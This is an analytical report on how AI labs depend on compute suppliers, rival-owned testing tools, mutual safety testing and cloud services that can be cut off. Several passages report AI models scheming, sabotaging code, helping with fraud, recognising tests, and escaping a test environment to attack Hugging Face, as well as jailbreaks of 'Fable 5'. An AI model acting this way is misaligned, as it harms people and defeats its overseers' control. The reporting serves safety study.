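In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, according to the investor site inter.capital. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In the same month, Anthropic also ordered several gigawatts of Google's own AI chips, measured by the electrical power they will draw, from Google and the chip designer Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). In its announcement, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and said that using several kinds of chip made it more resilient.

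The new Google chips would start to arrive only in 2027, and Anthropic was already short of computing power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold. Anthropic had to limit how much customers could use Claude.

SpaceX had the opposite problem. xAI had built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to train its Grok models, but Grok never had enough users to fill it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers also struggled with delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to other sites. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a paying tenant would look better to investors than idle chips. Musk had called Anthropic "evil"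 in February, but on 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1.

| Supplier | Capacity | Price | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips | More than $100 billion over ten years | No 90-day exit open to both sides |
| Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, 2027 to 2031 | Not announced | No 90-day exit open to both sides |
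| SpaceX, as of June 2026 | About 325,000 Nvidia chips | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| SpaceX, as of October 2026 | Larger, with full delivery due in December | About $3.1 billion a month, up to $120.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

### Two accounts of the SpaceX lease

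SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in the filing for its share sale. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, and either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Eight days later Musk described a much shorter commitment, a 180-day lease after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, Reuters reported. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if compute became very scarce, but would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

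The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The payments end in May 2029 if nobody cancels. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that SpaceX's final prospectus of 12 June added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. Three months plus the 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been describing the earliest possible exit. Taken literally, though, his words would give Anthropic 180 days and then another 90, three months more than the prospectus does.

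SpaceX also had a reason to emphasise how easily it could leave. A company must publish any contract on which its business substantially depends, and on 29 May the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, asked whether SpaceX had considered publishing the contracts. SpaceX did not publish them, replying that the rule did not apply because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

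The 180 days, counted from the announcement, ended on 2 November. The deal continued because the companies had already agreed to new and larger terms. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that a late-September draft of Anthropic's share filing valued the deal at up to $84.5 billion. The version Anthropic published on 26 October raised that to up to $120.5 billion. Under the new terms SpaceX cannot leave before early April 2027, whereas the June terms would have let it leave in early November.

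Nobody outside the companies knows whether the lease will last much longer than that. *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (东方财富网, 12 November 2026) reported secondhand, from a meeting between Anthropic executives and analysts, that the contracts would not run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take all the compute back, but that he expected the opposite.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

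Within about a day of the announcement, Musk claimed that SpaceX had a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release did not mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Nobody appears to have published a contract that contains it. The termination terms SpaceX described to investors concern only notice.

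Musk's statement does not define harm or specify who would judge it. If the contract is equally vague, SpaceX would presumably decide first, and Anthropic would have to ask a court or an arbitrator to restore its compute. Even a quick ruling could come too late for Anthropic's waiting customers. Once the notice periods open in 2027, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so it would need a harm clause only to act before then or to act immediately.

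A power like this could be useful for safety. If a lab lost control of a model, an outside data centre owner could physically switch off the computers. But SpaceX owns a competing lab and would gain from a finding against Anthropic, so a regulator or an independent panel would be a much better judge.

So far Musk's threshold for harm seems high. AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations during a test, but SpaceX still enlarged Anthropic's lease in the autumn. In July Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. His main doubt was that Musk "can change his mind".

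### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Amazon invests in Anthropic and is its main cloud supplier. It also sells Claude to its cloud customers while developing competing AI products. In June, Amazon was the source of the evidence behind the American export order against Fable 5.

Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to make Fable produce information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The government issued its order the next day.

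In computer security, responsible disclosure means privately telling the maker of a flawed product and allowing time for a fix before publishing anything. Amazon did keep the technique out of public view, and if it believed the flaw threatened national security, officials were reasonable people to tell. Officials may even have asked Amazon for the information. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had requested Amazon's feedback on the model, and Amazon said in a statement that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning. David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the source of the report as a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they issued the order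 reluctantly after Amodei refused.

Amazon also had a lot to lose by damaging Anthropic. It marked up its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which cites Amazon's quarterly report. A weaker Anthropic would find it harder to spend the $100 billion it has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

Amazon could have a conflict of interest without having wanted the ban. Even if its researchers were entirely sincere, a company with this many interests in the outcome should not be the main source of evidence for taking a competitor's product off the market. Amazon has also not answered the most important questions. Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable's safeguards and when it had first told Anthropic. If Amazon went to the government before Anthropic had a fair chance to respond, it departed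 from normal practice.

Katie Moussouris, the security expert who reviewed Amazon's report, thought the finding was minor. The technique did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous skill, combining several software flaws into a complete attack without human help. She also wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make Fable less useful to defenders. About 100 security professionals, some from Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter calling on the government to withdraw the order.

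Moussouris did the review at Anthropic's request, so the appointment was not neutral. One official reportedly dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which is not evidence against the analysis. Later events support only part of the analysis. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time, but it also interferes with harmless programming, as Moussouris predicted.

Her assessment is about how serious the flaw was, and an honest researcher can overrate a flaw. The evidence fits a sincere warning followed by an excessive government response at least as well as it fits an attack on a competitor. Amazon also doesn't seem to have needed its position as Anthropic's cloud supplier to find the flaw, since its researchers worked with prompts. Its influence came from its standing with officials, who acted within a day. CAISI could have repeated the test before the order so that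 nobody had to rely on Amazon's word.

### What a sudden loss of compute would do to safety work

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Neither figure shows how much went to safety.

Some safety work needs more compute as the number of customers grows. Classifiers have to check conversations as they happen, so Anthropic could save compute on them only by serving fewer people or checking less. Other safety work competes for compute with training new models. Testers may need to run a model on the same long task many times, and researchers have to retrain models to see whether a fix works. The compute that Anthropic promised the American government in June has to come from the same supply.

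A lab that suddenly lost much of its computing capacity would have to choose which of these uses to cut. Anthropic would be under pressure to protect its paying customers, because many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. It could delay its next model, which would free a great deal of compute and leave less to test. But a lab that fears falling behind may prefer to shorten the tests or postpone research that has no launch date. Outsiders would probably not notice, because companies rarely announce experiments they didn't run.

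The amount at risk is large. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion spending on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly that amount in the same quarter from "Customer B," which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. Because short-term compute costs much more per unit, it made up less than half of the capacity Anthropic bought.

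### What Anthropic tells investors about its suppliers

Anthropic warns investors about depending on competitors in its S-1, the registration statement for its share sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and compute requirements that could inform their own strategies, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Companies list risks broadly in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers both possible but is not evidence that a supplier has done either.

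These companies have less influence as shareholders than their investments might suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. The lack of votes does not limit what they can do as suppliers.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence through Anthropic Direct, a programme under which it leases computing equipment in data centres dedicated to its use. Around 30 September it began signing leases that will cost $125.2 billion over five years. Partners will still run the sites and secure the buildings and power.

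### Would a supplier really cut Anthropic off?

Some analysts think the SpaceX deal made Anthropic's computing supply more secure. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) raised the company's "compute independence" score from 5.0 to 8.0 because of it. Anthropic has also committed $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to AWS and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), and it has spent years building software that spreads work across different companies' chips. If one supplier left, Anthropic would be able to keep most of its work going with the others.

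SpaceX needs the income, too. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Customer B provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that by November SpaceX was earning more than half of its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. If SpaceX cut off one customer over a dispute, the other would have good reason to look for another supplier.

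These are strong reasons to doubt that any supplier will suddenly cut Anthropic off. They are less reassuring about a supplier that leaves with proper notice, because another supplier can replace it only if it has spare capacity. Both SpaceX agreements could be over by the end of May. At the full rate, SpaceX's compute would cost $37.2 billion a year, while Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's payments for longer-term compute from all its other suppliers at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion of commitments can still be cancelled or depend on conditions such as a partner's financing, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the same date. Anthropic could therefore be short of compute for at least four months, and probably longer.

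SpaceX's need for revenue is also less reassuring when compute is scarce, because SpaceX can quickly find another customer and Anthropic can't easily find another supplier. The reverse is true when compute is plentiful. SpaceX told the SEC in June that the shortage would make its capacity easy to rent to someone else. If that is still true next spring, losing Anthropic would cost SpaceX little.

A price rise is more likely than a shutdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel the agreements and offer them again at two or three times the price, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow data centre construction. Musk replied that the clause worked both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap. At double the price, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $6.2 billion a month,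 more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly, so the burden would be lighter by spring, but it would still have to find the money. SpaceX could impose such an increase without citing safety as a reason.

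## Rival labs that own each other's testing tools and test each other's models

AI labs also depend on other companies for the software and data they use to test their models. In the nine months from June 2025, Meta bought almost half of one such supplier and OpenAI agreed to buy two more. All three suppliers had other AI developers as customers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models.

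### What the owner of a testing tool can see or withdraw

The simplest testing tools send a model a long list of prompts, score its answers and log what it did. Training trackers let researchers see whether a change made a model better or worse while the lab is still building it. Labs also pay data suppliers, which hire people to write difficult prompts, compare answers and label the harmful ones. A lab can use the labels to train a model or to check the lab's automatic scoring.

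How much the owner can see depends mostly on where the tool runs. A tester that installs the tool on its own computers may reveal nothing to the owner. If the owner hosts the tool, it can read the prompts and results, much as the host of a model can, and it can shut down the service.

A hosted training tracker holds records like those in a lab's research notebook. Neptune, the tracker OpenAI bought, records details such as gradients, which are used to correct a model's errors during training (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Researchers can use it to compare thousands of training runs. A competitor with those records could see which of a lab's ideas had worked.

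People who label data have to read it, so their employer can hardly avoid seeing it. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the investment research firm Sacra, lists unreleased model outputs, safety data, scoring rules for tests and product plans among the things AI labs give data-labeling companies.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI labelled data for most of the large AI developers, including Google and OpenAI. On 12 June 2025 Meta announced a $14.3 billion investment in the company (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2025). Meta received a 49% nonvoting stake in a deal that valued Scale at more than $29 billion (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, went to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board (Nguyen, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*, 2025). So although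 Meta could not vote, one of its senior employees helped oversee a company that handled its competitors' data.

Google, Scale's largest customer, decided within days to leave and began talks with Scale's competitors about taking over the work. It had spent $150 million with Scale in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling back too, but OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI would stay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*).

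Three days after Nolan's article, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was leaving Scale after all. OpenAI said it had begun winding down the work before Meta invested, and Scale had supplied only a small part of its data. OpenAI's departure is therefore weaker evidence than Google's that labs will not share a supplier with a rival.

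Nobody has shown that Meta obtained a competitor's data through Scale. The documented harm fell mainly on Scale, which lost business because customers thought a leak was possible. These customers could leave on suspicion alone because other companies sold similar labelling, so switching was inconvenient and cost money but did not stop their work. Leaving protected only their future data, since Scale's staff had already seen what they had sent.

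### OpenAI's purchase of Neptune

Neptune's customers lost much more. Its founder announced on 3 December 2025 that the company had agreed to join OpenAI and would stop serving outside customers within months (Niedźwiedź, *We are joining OpenAI*). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), OpenAI agreed to pay in stock, reportedly less than $400 million, and had already used Neptune's tools for more than a year. OpenAI planned to keep the tools for its own researchers.

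Outside customers had about three months to leave. Neptune (2025) offered refunds for unused time, a data export tool and guides to at least six replacement products. It added the last guide only 16 days before the deadline. On 6 March 2026 it switched off the hosted service and permanently deleted everything customers had left there, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*.

Some customers ran Neptune on their own computers, and their copies kept working. But Neptune's *FAQ* says these copies will work only while the customer's licence key is valid, and Neptune stopped offering support and new copies of the software on 8 March. Running a tool privately stops its owner from watching customers use it, but the owner can still withdraw the tool if the licence expires.

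Trainy, a company that built one of the replacements, described customers "panicking" about losing years of records and having to rewrite their code in a hurry (Y Combinator's *Pluto*). Trainy wanted those customers, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but the deadline and the deletion were real. It is unclear how many customers didn't export their records in time.

For safety work, the training records may be harder to replace than the software. If a model turns out to deceive its users, researchers may want to check those records to find out when the behaviour began. A lab can install a new tracker in weeks, but it would have to repeat the training to recreate lost records, which would often cost too much.

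The suspicion that OpenAI would read its competitors' records is less well supported. Neptune promised not to pass customers' content to OpenAI, and there is no sign that it broke the promise.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Three days after Neptune's service ended, OpenAI announced it would buy Promptfoo for an undisclosed price (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities*, 2026). Promptfoo tests software built on AI models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Ian Webster started it in his spare time while leading a team of AI engineers at the chat service Discord (The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*). By the time of the sale, more than 350,000 developers had used it.

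Promptfoo is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that it would stay open source and keep supporting models from many developers. OpenAI also promised to continue the open-source project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that use AI agents.

There is no documented harm to Promptfoo's users. They have some reason for suspicion, because OpenAI could be slow to support a competitor's new model or could choose tests on which its own models do well. It could also see results that customers stored in a hosted version. But users can inspect changes to the open-source code and, if they dislike them, "fork" it (develop their own version from a copy), which Neptune's hosted customers could not do. A fork would still need people to maintain it, and Promptfoo's team of 23 was joining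 OpenAI.

### Inspect, the British government's testing software

AISI has offered Inspect, its testing framework, for free since May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scorer that judges the result. The procedure can let the model browse the web or write and run programs, and Inspect can confine those programs to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop them from affecting other computers. A tester can switch the same test from a GPT model to a Claude model by changing one setting. The tester keeps the logs, so AISI does not see them.

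Inspect therefore gives AISI little leverage over its users, but those users still need someone to maintain it. AI companies change how outside software connects to their models, so an old copy of Inspect will gradually stop working with new models. Many tests also use a second AI model to score the answers. If that model is Claude or GPT, the tester needs an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, even though Inspect is free.

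Updates are a more serious weakness, because a user who installs one trusts whoever wrote it. In 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins took about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust before adding the backdoor to an official release.

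Sabotage of a testing tool might be harder to notice. If an update made a scorer count evasive answers as refusals, many models would seem safer at once, without any slowdown to make testers suspicious. Testers can keep using a version they have checked and repeat some old tests before accepting a new version, but few are likely to do this for every update.

Testing software can also distort results without sabotage, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. UK AISI improved its own software until models could no longer reliably tell its simulated environment from real use. But when asked, they could still recognise alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

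### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their joint exercise on 27 August 2025. OpenAI had tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale.

OpenAI (2025) describes fairly limited access. Its testers reached Claude through the public API (application programming interface), the connection that customers' software uses to send prompts to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. The models were still trained to refuse dangerous requests, so neither company saw how the other's model would behave without that training, which AISI can sometimes see.

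OpenAI ran tests it had built for its own models. In its scheming tests, it looked for cases where a model lied, broke a promise or deliberately did badly. In one, an AI agent had to revise a program that measured a success rate, knowing that its research funding depended on a low result. OpenAI checked whether the agent would add bugs to lower the number.

| OpenAI's test | Size or method | Main result |
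|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Prompts designed to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models |
| Answering factual questions without looking anything up | Questions about real people and other subjects | Claude models refused as much as 70% of the time; o3 gave more correct answers and more false ones |
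| Scheming | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least overall; the two companies' models differed very little |

Anthropic tested, among other things, whether OpenAI's models would help with misuse, sabotage a task or try to preserve themselves. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more readily than o3 did, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Every model Anthropic tested except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

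The exercise seems to have confirmed known problems more than it revealed new ones. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. It found some of Anthropic's unusual scenarios valuable, including tests of whistleblowing. A tester with different habits can check for problems the developer has neglected, but OpenAI would have gained more if it had received the findings before the models went on sale.

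Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the exercise, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Even so, OpenAI had lost access to Anthropic's models before the results were public.

### The second exchange that did not happen

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported the talks in September. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the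 other's data.

The companies dropped the deal for reasons that are not public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests several obstacles to any such arrangement, based on general reasoning rather than knowledge of the talks. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A rival that can send thousands of test prompts receives thousands of answers it could train on. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to address this, but testers would still remember what they had learned about a competitor's weaknesses.

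Legal liability is another obstacle. Ehsan quotes Elon Musk, who proposed something similar and said that if a lab released a model after a rival's warning, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A company that agrees to testing therefore creates evidence that a court might later use against it, a risk it could avoid by refusing. The same liability benefits the public, because it gives the company a strong reason to fix any problems the rival finds.

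Competition law may make lawyers even more cautious. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The Sherman Act is the main American law against agreements that restrain competition. Testing a rival's product is very different from agreeing to slow down, but if one lab's findings led another to postpone a launch, a plaintiff could try to present the exchange as part of such an agreement.

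Interest in cooperation has grown since the talks. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, working together, had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The proposed deal might not have prevented this, because it covered only models already on sale and the escape began in a test. By mid-September, OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal (2026, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*). There does not seem to have been a second round of mutual testing.

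### Whether rivals make good testers

Few outsiders know as much about testing a frontier model as the people who build competing ones. A competitor has a strong reason to look for faults, but also a reason to exaggerate what it finds. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI had an opportunity to make Claude look worse and did not take it, which is some evidence that a competitor won't always exaggerate.

In the jailbreak test, an automatic scorer rated Claude below OpenAI's best models. OpenAI's researchers read many of the answers themselves and concluded that most of the difference came from scoring errors, which affected Claude more often. OpenAI published two Claude answers to a prompt from a landlord who wanted to keep out families, old people and disabled people without saying so. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria and advised applying them equally to everyone, while Sonnet 4 refused more bluntly.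 The scorer passed Sonnet 4's answer but failed Opus 4's.

This is only one exercise, and each company knew that the other was about to publish results on its models, which probably encouraged fairness. Amazon did not face that pressure when it took its finding about Fable 5 to American officials in June 2026. But mutual testing could also make both sides too lenient, because a tester that needs the other company's goodwill has a reason to overlook faults, as the auditors in Gujarat had. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs could certify each other's models without making them much safer, while smaller competitors struggled to pay for the same checks.

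Even honest rivals produce results that are hard to compare. OpenAI had designed several of its tests around weaknesses in its own models, so Claude may have done well partly because nobody had searched as hard for Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against sweeping conclusions. A fairer comparison would need tests that several labs helped write.

Labs can do much of this testing without an agreement between them. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers from Anthropic and AISI, tested models from several developers. They used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that runs on Inspect, and found models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud. Anyone with ordinary API access can attempt such tests, unless the developer objects under its terms of use. A formal agreement is still useful for relaxing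 external safeguards and could, in principle, cover unreleased models.

Independent testers avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are giving them more work. But in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about how independent these groups are and about the quality of the science.

It may be better to let rivals write the tests and have someone else run them. OpenAI found the 2025 tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standard software for future rounds, and said AISI and CAISI could help. If Anthropic wrote a test in Inspect, AISI could run it on an unreleased OpenAI model and report the failures to OpenAI alone. Anthropic would contribute its skill without seeing the model's answers and could not inflate the score, but OpenAI would still have to give AISI the model.

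## Cloud, satellite and AI services that suppliers cut off or limited

Between 2022 and 2026, suppliers cut off or limited services used by an international court, an Indian oil refiner and the armed forces of Ukraine, Israel and the United States. AI testers rent the same kinds of services, partly from the same companies, though none of these customers was testing AI models.

| User | Who decided, and on what ground | What stopped, and how fast | Replacement |
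|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | The US government, through sanctions; who disconnected the account is unclear | One official's email, within about three months | A Swiss email service at once; new office software for the whole court later |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, after European sanctions | Email and Teams, four days after the sanctions; restored eight days later | An Indian email provider |
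| Ukraine's armed forces, 2022 | Elon Musk, who feared escalation | Reportedly coverage around Kherson, immediately; Musk also refused to switch on coverage near Crimea, which had never been active | No full substitute |
| Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft, under terms that forbid mass surveillance | Some storage and AI services, seven weeks after a news report | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
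| The Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic kept two limits on use; the government then ended the relationship | All military use of Claude, over more than seven months | Models from other American companies |

### Two cut-offs under sanctions

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services, including email accounts, to a person under such sanctions without a licence.

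The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied in June that the company had cut off the court, and the company said that "at no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." But it acknowledged being in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, because Khan could lose his email while the court kept its service. Microsoft told the New York Times that the decision was made in consultation with the court, which leaves open who turned off the account. Even if the court did, it is very unlikely that it would have disconnected its own prosecutor without the American sanctions.

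Microsoft also said it had since changed its policies. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, their email accounts kept working. The sanctions law had not changed, so Microsoft seems to have had some choice about how to apply it. But Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who was sanctioned in August, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

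In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court (ICC) would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government, and the court confirmed the plan. With about 1,800 workstations, the court can't switch in a day, as one person changing email provider can. Microsoft had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court acted because it feared losing the service, much as Copeland's theory of trade expectations would predict.

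Nayara Energy had less warning. The company, 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs a refinery in Gujarat with roughly 8% of India's refining capacity. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. On 22 July Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and Nayara's employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara moved its email to the Indian provider Rediff and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service on 30 July, and Nayara withdrew the case.

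Nayara mainly argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and business done there, and Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, so its lawyers had reason to be careful. But the quick restoration suggests that Microsoft had more legal freedom to keep serving Nayara than it first used. A supplier that operates in many countries may apply the strictest sanctions to a customer elsewhere because a mistake could be expensive, and the customer then loses service under a law its own government never adopted.

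Nayara's eight days without email were a nuisance, and an Indian competitor of its supplier could partly fill the gap. A testing body might find it much harder to recover from losing the cloud account that held its test environments and results, especially in the weeks before a model's release.

### What American authorities can demand from an American cloud

Sanctions can stop a service, while the CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) lets American investigators obtain data that customers have stored with it. Congress passed the act in March 2018, when Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland. Cloud and email providers under American jurisdiction must now comply with American orders for data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they keep it, including in data centres in London or Frankfurt.

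Under the Act, federal investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of an account, even when the files are foreign. A judge must first find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. Investigators serve the warrant on the provider, and a court can forbid the provider from telling its customer.

The CLOUD Act lets the provider object to disclosure if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and complying could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. For customers in countries without an agreement, the provider must argue more generally that the court should respect foreign law. Even if the provider has good grounds to object, an American judge weighs the two countries' interests and may still order disclosure.

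Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He added that this had not happened.

Suppose a British testing institute keeps confidential results on an American company's servers in London. Suppose also that an American prosecutor is investigating whether an AI lab illegally let foreigners use a restricted model, something the June 2026 export order briefly banned. The prosecutor could seek a warrant for the institute's logs, which would show who had used the model and when. If a court also ordered that the warrant be kept secret, the institute might not find out for months.

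The institute would lose little if it had already sent those results to the American developer, since the prosecutor could get them from the developer. It would lose more if the files covered a French model or advice to British ministers, which no American company would otherwise have seen. Developers in other countries might also hesitate to share a model with the institute if they thought American investigators could read the findings.

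Encryption helps with part of this problem. The Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data, so if the institute encrypts its reports and keeps the keys elsewhere, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. Encryption is harder to use during a test, because the computers running the model normally need readable prompts. The institute could run its most sensitive tests on its own machines, or consider one of the "sovereign" cloud products that companies now sell to governments with similar concerns.

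American intelligence agencies, as well as criminal investigators, can reach data held abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, separately allowed these agencies to compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The CLOUD Act's warrant requirement therefore only partly protects a foreign public body.

### Starlink in Ukraine

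SpaceX turned on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine days after Russia invaded in February 2022. The Ukrainian army soon relied on it to fly drones and direct artillery, often in places where Russia had destroyed or jammed other communications.

That September, Ukraine sent naval drones that used Starlink to attack the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea. Starlink coverage had never been on near the coast, and Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage there, but he later corrected this account.

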